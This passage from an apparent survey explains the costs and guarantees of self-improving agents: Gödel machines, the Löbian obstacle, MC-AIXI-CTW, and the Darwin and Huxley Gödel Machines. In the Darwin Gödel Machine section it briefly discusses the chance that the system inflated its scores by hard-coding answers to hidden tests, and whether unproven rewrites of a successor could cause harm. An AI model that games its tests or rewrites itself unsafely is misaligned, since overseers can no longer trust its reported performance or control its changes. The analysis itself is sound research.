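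The advantage of a modifiable prover is less certain. The machine can replace its prover only after its current prover finds a proof justifying the change. Until then, the machine has a constant overhead of its own.

### The cost of the first proof

Schmidhuber's initial searcher applies Levin search to proof techniques in rounds. Each technique w has a probability P(w), which determines its share of the time. If the language has K instructions and w consists of l(w) of them, one possible choice is P(w) = K^(−l(w)). After each test, the searcher undoes the technique's changes to temporary storage.

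Suppose that some technique w needs at most f(k) steps to produce a proof of difficulty k. The search then takes

O(f(k)/P(w)) steps.

Since 1/P(w) doesn't depend on k, Schmidhuber simplifies this to O(f(k)) and calls the search asymptotically optimal. The same kind of simplification hides AIXItl's set-up time.

Schmidhuber's proof search has an advantage over Hutter's, which tries all proofs in order of length. A short program with a loop may generate a long proof that repeats the same argument for a thousand similar cases. Schmidhuber's search can find that program quickly, while Hutter's would take time exponential in the proof's length to reach the proof.

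But the factor 1/P(w) grows very quickly with the length of the technique. With 50 instructions to choose from, a technique of 20 instructions has a factor of 50²⁰, or about 10³⁴. The following table assumes the technique itself runs for 1,000 steps on a computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps per second. It ignores the time for e(1) and for restoring the memory.

| Instructions in the technique | Factor 1/P(w) | Search time |
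|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.8 × 10¹⁶ | 98 seconds |
| 12 | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 2.8 days |
| 14 | 6.1 × 10²³ | 19 years |
| 16 | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 48,000 years |
| 20 | 9.5 × 10³³ | 300 billion years |

The machine therefore doesn't press the lever, and earns nothing, until it finds the proof. That delay counts in u just as AIXItl's set-up does. If the lever proof needs a technique of 12 instructions and AIXItl gets half of the computing time, the machine starts pressing after about six days. With a technique of 14 instructions, the search would take almost 40 years. A 67-day set-up would take 134 days at half speed, so AIXItl would finish it long before the searcher could interrupt it.

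Once the machine has found one target theorem and kept its searcher, it can use the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver to build later techniques from earlier ones. This can speed up the search for later rewrites, but not the search for the first one.

Schmidhuber ends his paper by asking which generally useful theorems a designer should add as axioms to reduce this overhead, so that the first searcher doesn't have to prove them from scratch. If a well-chosen axiom shortens the necessary technique from 20 instructions to 12, the search in the table takes 2.8 days instead of 300 billion years.

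He doesn't answer the question, and adding as many axioms as possible would not be a good solution. Proof techniques select axioms by number, and larger numbers generally take more instructions to compute, so some axioms in a long list would take more computation to use. Each added axiom about the environment could also be wrong, and a designer who supplies more of the proof leaves less of the self-improvement to the machine.

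### Improvements without a proof

A Gödel machine ignores every improvement whose benefit it can't prove. Schmidhuber accepts this limitation and argues that, without a proof, humans "cannot do much either". This seems wrong about engineering, where programmers regularly adopt changes that did well in tests, without proving that the changes will raise anyone's expected utility.

He has a better reply to the related objection that formal proof is unsuited to an uncertain world. Utility is an expected value, so a target theorem can be about probabilities. The machine can enter test results into a proof as observations and reason about them with the axioms of probability. But it still has to prove that the expected utility is higher given those results, which requires environment axioms that relate past results to the future.

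Gödel's first incompleteness theorem sets a stricter limit. Any consistent formal system of the usual kind that includes arithmetic cannot prove some true statements, and the statement that a rewrite is useful may be one of them. Schmidhuber concedes that one can construct environments and utility functions for which the machine never proves a target theorem, so it would run e(1) for its entire lifetime.

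Schmidhuber (2009), in *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel*, also lists Rice's theorem among the limits of his design. The theorem states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the function it computes has a given non-trivial property. In the most pessimistic reading, only trivial improvements are provable. Schmidhuber replies that the theorem concerns functions with infinitely many inputs, while a machine with a limited life deals with a limited number of events. Rice's theorem also rules out only a method that works for all programs, not a proof about one particular program, such as the lever proof.

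Another objection is that the machine might replace its utility function with one that gives huge rewards for nothing. The target theorem prevents this as long as the axioms are true, because it measures the value of every rewrite with the present utility function. An agent that values lever presses gains nothing under that function by coming to value something else and no longer pressing.

### Trusting a successor

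It is harder to see what prevents later rewrites from doing damage. Schmidhuber answers that the machine makes a change only if it can prove that the change is useful for all the later changes it leads to. He writes that, in this sense, all levels of self-improvement collapse into one.

Such a proof has to deal with the successor's own proof search. If the successor uses the same axioms, the machine could argue that the successor will only make changes it has proved to be good, so its changes will be good. This assumes that the axioms never prove anything false. In particular, they must be consistent, meaning that they never prove 0 = 1. As with Hsearch, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out a proof of the axioms' consistency from the axioms themselves, so the machine can't complete the argument.

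Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this difficulty in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle, after a theorem by Martin Löb. The theorem states that if a system proves "if φ is provable, then φ is true", it also proves φ. This rules out the simplest remedy, which is to have the machine trust all its own proofs that an action is at least as good as doing nothing. Such a machine could prove this about every action, including the most harmful.

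*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) studies a simplified agent similar to a Gödel machine. The agent has a fallback policy, which may be as cautious as doing nothing, and a component that suggests other actions. It follows a suggestion only if the suggestion comes with a proof that the action is at least as good as the fallback. The designers can trust this agent if they believe its axioms, but the agent can't use the same reasoning to justify creating a successor of the same design with the same axioms.

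The obstacle also prevents a mistake. Suppose the agent's only goal is for someone to press a button eventually. If it trusts its future reasoning, it can argue that it doesn't need to press the button now, because at the next step it will either press it or have a proof that the button will get pressed later. The same argument works at every step, so the agent never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. An agent that can't trust its successor has no proof that waiting is safe, so it presses the button.

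Fallenstein and Soares identify two problems for Gödel machines. The first is that a Gödel machine can't prove that a successor with the same axioms is reliable. It could restrict itself to successors with weaker axioms, but each such rewrite would reduce its ability to reason. The second, they argue, is that the machine can't prove that any action is strictly better than continuing as before, because it can't rule out that its own axioms are inconsistent. A proof searcher with inconsistent axioms can prove anything, so if the machine leaves it running, it might happen to approve the best possible policy.

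One partial solution is a series of theories in which each proves that the one below it is reliable. An agent that starts with the seventh theory above the standard axioms of set theory can justify only seven rewrites of this kind. Fallenstein found a more promising, infinite series in which each theory proves that the next is reliable for a restricted class of statements, such as "up to time n, the AI does not destroy the world", for every n. This allows an unlimited number of rewrites, and it can handle discounted sums of reward if a computer can calculate the utilities and discounts exactly. Fallenstein and Soares showed how to use the series in their own model, but had difficulty applying their methods to the Gödel machine.

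Probabilistic reasoning may be another solution. Schmidhuber suggests a probabilistic version of his machine and notes that a prediction with a probability below 1 need not contradict an observation that differs from it. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically. Armstrong did not prove that such agents would preserve their properties when they rewrite themselves, but the paper sketches basic results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility. However, Fallenstein and Soares mention a probabilistic system that is still subject to the procrastination paradox.

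### The lever rewrite and self-trust

The program that presses the lever is a simple loop with no proof searcher, so the machine can analyse it completely without relying on any later reasoning. Schmidhuber's claim that a rewrite must be good for all later rewrites holds trivially here because this program makes no further rewrites.

The rewrite also avoids the problem with strict improvement. Even if the axioms are inconsistent and the searcher would approve the best possible policy immediately after t₁, that policy can't earn more than 1 per step, and it would start pressing later. The upper bound on the utility of waiting holds whatever the searcher would approve, so the lever proof doesn't assume the axioms are consistent. The argument of Fallenstein and Soares therefore doesn't hold in cases where waiting loses reward and the rewrite already earns the maximum. The procrastination paradox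 doesn't arise either, since the machine loses reward with every step it waits.

These conditions are very restrictive. Suppose the rewrite earned only 0.9 per step while the maximum was still 1. With a million steps left, switching would earn about 900,000, but the current searcher might soon approve a program that earns almost a million. To justify the switch, the machine would have to prove that this won't happen. If the new program also kept searching, the machine would have to compare the two proof searches and show that the new one's results would be no worse.

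The faster set-up for AIXItl has this problem too. It helps in every environment if one ignores later rewrites, but the machine can't simply ignore them. A change to e(1) may alter which rewrites the searcher approves, and some of those might be harmful if the axioms are unsound. The machine could avoid this problem by proving that the searcher would make the same later rewrites with or without the change.

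Schmidhuber's own example of an easy target theorem is a rewrite that doubles the speed of a subroutine of the proof searcher. This is a harder case than the lever, although it looks just as obvious. A faster searcher is useful because it lets the machine make later rewrites sooner, which helps only if those rewrites are good. He doesn't explain how the machine would prove that they are.

His remark about finite lives suggests a possible answer. A successor that runs for N steps can find only proofs that take at most N steps to write down. Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent the machine from proving that none of these leads to a contradiction, because it could in principle check them all. But checking them all would take at least as long as the successor runs, so the machine would need a much shorter proof for the rewrite to be worthwhile.

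## Starting programs that have been built

Several working programs take their design from AIXI or the Gödel machine. They don't search for proofs, so they avoid the longest delays, but each gives up part of the original guarantee. They also use up resources before they perform well.

### MC-AIXI-CTW

AIXI weighs every program that fits its history and looks ahead through every possible future, and no computer can do either in full. In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) built MC-AIXI-CTW, an agent that approximates both on an ordinary workstation. Kim and Lee later compared this agent with AIQI-CTW.

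For prediction, the agent replaces programs with trees that predict the next bit of the history from the most recent bits. One such tree might look only at the last bit if it was a 1, but at the last two bits if it was a 0. Each of these cases, or contexts, has its own probability, which the agent learns by counting. If a zeros and b ones have followed a context so far, the probability that the next bit is a 1 is

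(b + ½) / (a + b + 1).

After three ones and one zero, this is 0.7.

The agent doesn't know how many past bits matter, so it mixes the predictions of all trees up to some maximum depth D. Like AIXI, it gives more weight to trees with short descriptions. There are 458,330 trees with a depth of at most 5, and each further level roughly squares this number. The agent avoids listing them by keeping one large tree of contexts. For each context shorter than D bits, it calculates the probability of all the bits that have followed it as

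P = ½ · P(from the counts for this context) + ½ · P₀ · P₁,

where P₀ and P₁ are the same quantities for the two contexts that include one more past bit. The first term belongs to trees that stop at this context and the second to trees that go further back. The value for the empty context is exactly the weighted mixture of all the trees, and a new bit changes only D + 1 of the contexts. This method is context tree weighting, the CTW in the agent's name.

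Full planning would be just as impractical as listing the trees. In tic-tac-toe, the agent has nine possible actions and 19,683 possible observations, so looking nine cycles ahead means considering about 10⁴⁷ sequences, even if one ignores the rewards. MC-AIXI-CTW instead simulates a limited number of possible futures:

1. It chooses an action and draws an observation and reward from the probabilities in its context trees.
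2. It repeats this until it reaches a situation it hasn't simulated before. From there, it acts at random up to a horizon of m cycles.
3. It adds up the rewards and updates the average for every action on the path.

In situations it has already simulated, it first tries any untried action and then chooses the action a with the highest value of

average reward + C · √(log T / Tₐ),

where the average is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, T is the number of visits to the situation, Tₐ is the number of times it has tried a there, and C is a constant. The second term favours actions that it has rarely tried. As the number of simulations grows, the averages approach the values that full planning would give. The agent can stop at any time and take the action that looks best so far, so it needs no set-up phase.

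### What the agent learned in its test games

Veness and colleagues let the agent learn each game while it often acted at random. They then switched off the random actions and measured the agent's average reward over 5,000 cycles. The table lists what the agent needed to play almost optimally on a 2.53 GHz machine with eight cores.

| Game | Cycles of learning | Planning time per cycle | Average reward per cycle |
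|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with four cells | 5,000 | 0.1 s | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 0.5 s | 1.28 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 s | 1.12 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 12.6 s | 3.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 0.3 s | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 4.1 s | 0.60 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 2.5 s | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s | 0.06 |

In Tiger, one door hides a tiger and another hides a pot of gold. The reward is −100 for opening the tiger's door, 10 for finding the gold and −1 for listening, which locates the tiger correctly only 85 per cent of the time. In Extended Tiger, the agent can hear the tiger only while seated and has to stand up before it opens a door. Extended Tiger was the only game where planning several steps ahead made a large difference. With a simpler planner that chose every action after the first at random, the average reward fell from 3.97 to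 −0.97. In the other games the simpler planner did as well or nearly as well, which Veness and colleagues attribute to their "modest set of test domains".

Another test used a version of Pac-Man with about 10⁶⁰ possible states, where the agent sees only its immediate surroundings. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase them after eating a power pill.

The agent did at least as well as two earlier learning programs, U-Tree and Active-LZ, on all eight games where Veness and colleagues compared them. These results date from 2010, and the games were small even for that time. In Kim and Lee's more recent tests, AIQI-CTW got more reward than the agent in the same computing time.

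### What learning costs

The scores in the table leave out the reward that the agent lost while learning. In cycle t of the learning phase, it acted at random with probability ε · γᵗ. For tic-tac-toe, ε was 0.9999 and γ was 0.999999, so it acted at random in about 393,000 of the 500,000 learning cycles. The agent lost 3 points for an illegal move and 2 for a lost game, but the score of 0.60 does not include the penalties from the learning phase.

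A utility function that sums all rewards would count the agent's losses from random exploration. Suppose the agent has a lever that gives a reward of 1 per press, and its only other action earns nothing. With the settings for the four-cell maze, ε = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, it would take about 90 random actions in its life and lose about 45 rewards through them, plus a few more before its trees could predict the lever's reward. With the tic-tac-toe settings, it would lose about 500,000. Either loss is tiny compared with what AIXItl would lose during its set-up phase, and the agent would start earning within its first few cycles. It would therefore be a better fallback than AIXItl for a Gödel machine with a short life.

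### The guarantee that remains

Veness and colleagues prove that the agent's predictions converge in stationary, n-Markov environments. These are environments where the next observation and reward depend only on the current action and the last n cycles, and this dependence does not change over time. If D is large enough to cover these cycles, the expected sum of squared prediction errors over t cycles grows no faster than log t, so the average error tends to zero. The agent's estimate of the value of any fixed policy also converges.

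A case of Hutter's self-optimising theorem applies if the environment is also ergodic, so that the agent can recover from any mistake. If a Bayesian agent considers a countable class of such environments and plans exactly to the end of its life, its average reward approaches the optimum as its lifetime grows.

The program that played the games doesn't quite satisfy these conditions. Its contexts can have any probability between 0 and 1, which makes its class of models uncountable, and Veness and colleagues say that applying the theorem to it "isn't completely rigorous". It also looked only 2 to 12 cycles ahead. Planning its own exploration over a longer horizon would have taken too much computation, so it had to be forced to take random actions.

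A fast start therefore requires a much narrower class of environments. Even within that class, the number of contexts can be a very large constant. A tree that distinguishes all contexts of 40 bits has about a trillion leaves, and the agent can learn the probability at a leaf only by experiencing that context. Veness and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect their agent to cope with real images or sound.

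### Designs for a Gödel machine with proofs

Bas Steunebrink and Schmidhuber returned to the original design in *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* (2011) and in another paper in 2012. But nobody has completed a full implementation, so nobody has measured the delay before a first rewrite to compare it with AIXItl's set-up. Schmidhuber's question of which theorems to supply in advance remains open.

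*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) states that a feasible Gödel machine "remained elusive" until the arrival of powerful agents built on large language models. This overstates what the newer systems do, because they rewrite their own code without proving that the rewrites are useful.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) replaces the proof with tests on coding tasks. Zhang, Hu and colleagues argue that for most changes to an AI system, a proof of benefit is impossible in practice. For instance, a new tool for running tests may help one language model and hinder another, and no known axioms could be used to prove which will happen.

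Their machine starts with a simple coding agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a pretrained language model. The agent has one tool for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. It can change its own tools, instructions and way of working, but not the language model. Each of the 80 iterations in a run produces one new agent:

1. The machine chooses a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
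2. Another language model, o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent implements the proposal in its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks and, if it does well enough, a larger set.
5. The machine adds the new agent to the archive if it still runs and can still edit code. Otherwise it discards it.

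The new agent doesn't have to be better than its parent to enter the archive. Its score only affects how often the machine chooses it as a parent later. If α is the share of tasks an agent has solved and n is the number of its children that can edit code, its chance of selection is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) · 1 / (1 + n).

An agent that solves half of the tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5, about ten times that of a childless agent that solves a fifth of them. Once the stronger agent has ten working children, its weight falls to about 0.045, slightly below the weaker agent's. Any agent in the archive can thus become a parent unless its score is perfect. This was useful, because two ancestors of the best agent on one benchmark had scored lower than their parents.

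The Darwin Gödel Machine can tolerate harmful changes because it keeps earlier versions and tests each new one in an isolated environment. Like OOPS, it relies on being able to undo what it tries. Unlike a Gödel machine, it can't rewrite all of its software, since the archive and the selection rule are fixed.

### Scores and controls

Zhang and colleagues used two benchmarks. In SWE-bench Verified, the agent has to fix reported problems in Python software, and in Polyglot it has to write programs in several languages. They also ran three restricted versions of the machine to find out which parts of the design matter.

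| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full machine | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Only the latest working agent is kept | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The third row is the most informative about self-improvement. Even when the starting agent wrote every change, SWE-bench performance rose by 19 points, compared with 30 for the full system. The 11-point difference is apparently the benefit of letting improved agents make the changes. The archive seems to matter more, because a machine that kept only its latest working version gained almost nothing.

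Three complete runs on Polyglot averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the full machine's lead there is unlikely to be luck. Zhang and colleagues report no repeated runs for SWE-bench. The versions also had unequal budgets. A full SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the versions in the third and fifth rows cost about $10,000 each.

Choosing the best of many agents by their test scores also exaggerates the improvement, since some agents will have scored well by luck. The Polyglot scores in the table come from 50 tasks. On the full benchmark, the best agent solved 30.7 per cent rather than 38.0, still more than double the starting agent's 14.2 per cent.

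SWE-bench Verified has since turned out to be flawed. *SWE-bench Verified* (Epoch AI, September 2026) reports that OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent of them, about 16 per cent of the whole benchmark, have faulty tests that reject correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. The starting agent and its descendants took the same kind of test with the same model, so the gain probably reflects a real difference between them, but their absolute scores do not reliably measure coding ability.

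The machine could also have raised its scores by hard-coding solutions, because o1 saw the hidden tests when it proposed improvements. Zhang and colleagues inspected the changes and found none. The changes were general, such as editing part of a file instead of overwriting all of it, or making several attempts and having a language model choose the best. The best agent from SWE-bench also solved 28.9 per cent of Polyglot, about twice as much as the starting agent. Memorised answers would not easily explain that improvement.

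### The Huxley-Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent with a higher coding score will also produce better successors. Wang, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, question this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2026, first released in October 2025). They report a mismatch between an agent's coding score and its potential for self-improvement. They therefore evaluate an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. Their measure, clade metaproductivity (CMP), combines the benchmark results of the agent's descendants.

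*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes how the machine uses these results to choose which agent to modify next. The machine uses Thompson sampling, the method used earlier to choose between environments. For each agent, it draws a possible success rate from a distribution based on the clade's successes and failures, and a high draw makes that agent more likely to be chosen. Suppose one clade has solved 60 of 100 tasks and another 6 of 10. With a uniform prior, about a fifth of the draws for the second clade are above 0.7, compared with less than 2 per cent for the first. The machine therefore continues to explore clades with few results.

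*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* summarises a theorem that, under certain assumptions, access to the true CMP is enough to simulate a Gödel machine. This is plausible because a Gödel machine has to decide whether a rewrite is better than waiting, taking all later rewrites into account. If a single number summarised how well an agent's descendants would do, the machine could compare two such numbers and would not need a proof.

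But a real machine doesn't have access to the true CMP and can only estimate it from the descendants it has produced and tested so far. The theorem doesn't guarantee that decisions based on these estimates are optimal.

CMP is based on how well the descendants perform on tests and leaves out any reward the machine earns or misses while producing them. It can therefore replace Schmidhuber's utility u only if utility depends on the agents that the search eventually produces, with no deduction for search time. AIXItl's set-up phase would not lower that kind of utility either, provided it finished before the final evaluation. Such a utility function suits a laboratory that runs a search and then uses only the best agent, but not a machine that has to press a lever throughout its life.

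### Making the improvement procedure editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine's method for proposing changes is also fixed, because its designers wrote the instructions for o1 by hand. *Hyperagents* (2026) makes this method editable too, so a new version can change both how it solves tasks and how it proposes further changes. This matters most outside programming. An agent that gets better at coding may also get better at editing its own code, but there is no reason to expect this of an agent that gets better at an unrelated task.

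Allowing more parts to change brings the design closer to Schmidhuber's, but it doesn't restore his guarantee, because the machine still relies on test results. A change to the improvement procedure may show its effects only after several generations, so evaluating it fairly could take many more test runs than evaluating a new editing tool.

### Where the constant went

Hsearch and AIXItl have enormous constants because they search blindly. A change of 100 characters takes about 800 bits, so Levin search would give it roughly 2^(−800) of the computing time. The Darwin Gödel Machine made only 80 attempts on SWE-bench, and 51 per cent of the resulting agents could still edit code. Its language model serves the same purpose as the probability distribution P in Schmidhuber's definition of bias-optimality, because it makes useful changes far more likely than random ones.

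Most of the cost of that distribution was for pretraining, which other companies carried out before the machine's first step. The $22,000 covers only the use of the finished models. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) treats model calls, code repositories and evaluation feedback as outside resources, and argues that if these stay fixed, a single unchanging program with access to them could simulate the whole process of self-modification. Rewriting itself may make the machine faster or more reliable, but it can't extend the range of problems computable with those resources.

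The Polyglot results show how much can depend on the pretrained model. The agents used o3-mini during the search, and the best one reached 30.7 per cent. When Zhang and colleagues replaced o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the starting agent reached 32.0 per cent without any self-improvement and the best agent only 33.3 per cent, so most of the benefit of the search disappeared. But on SWE-bench, switching from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised the best agent to 59.5 per cent, while the starting agent scored only 19.0 per cent. Self-written code can thus remain valuable with a new model, but this isn't guaranteed.

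The other large cost is the evaluation runs, which serve as the machine's set-up phase. If reward is proportional to the share of tasks solved, an improvement from 20 to 50 per cent justifies using up to 60 per cent of the machine's life for set-up under the break-even rule. A two-week search is therefore worthwhile for a machine that lasts more than about 23 days, assuming it can't earn reward during the search.

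Another copy of the starting agent could work during the search, so the money spent on the search may matter more than the time. If each solved task were worth $10, the new agent would earn $3 more per attempted task, and the search would pay for itself after about 7,300 tasks. Breaking even would take more tasks if the new agent used more model calls per task, which is likely when it makes several attempts at each one.

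An agent can also improve while it works. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools as it solves software problems. Such an agent doesn't need a separate search phase before it can earn anything. But time spent on a new tool delays the current task, so the tool is worthwhile only if it saves enough time on that task or later ones.
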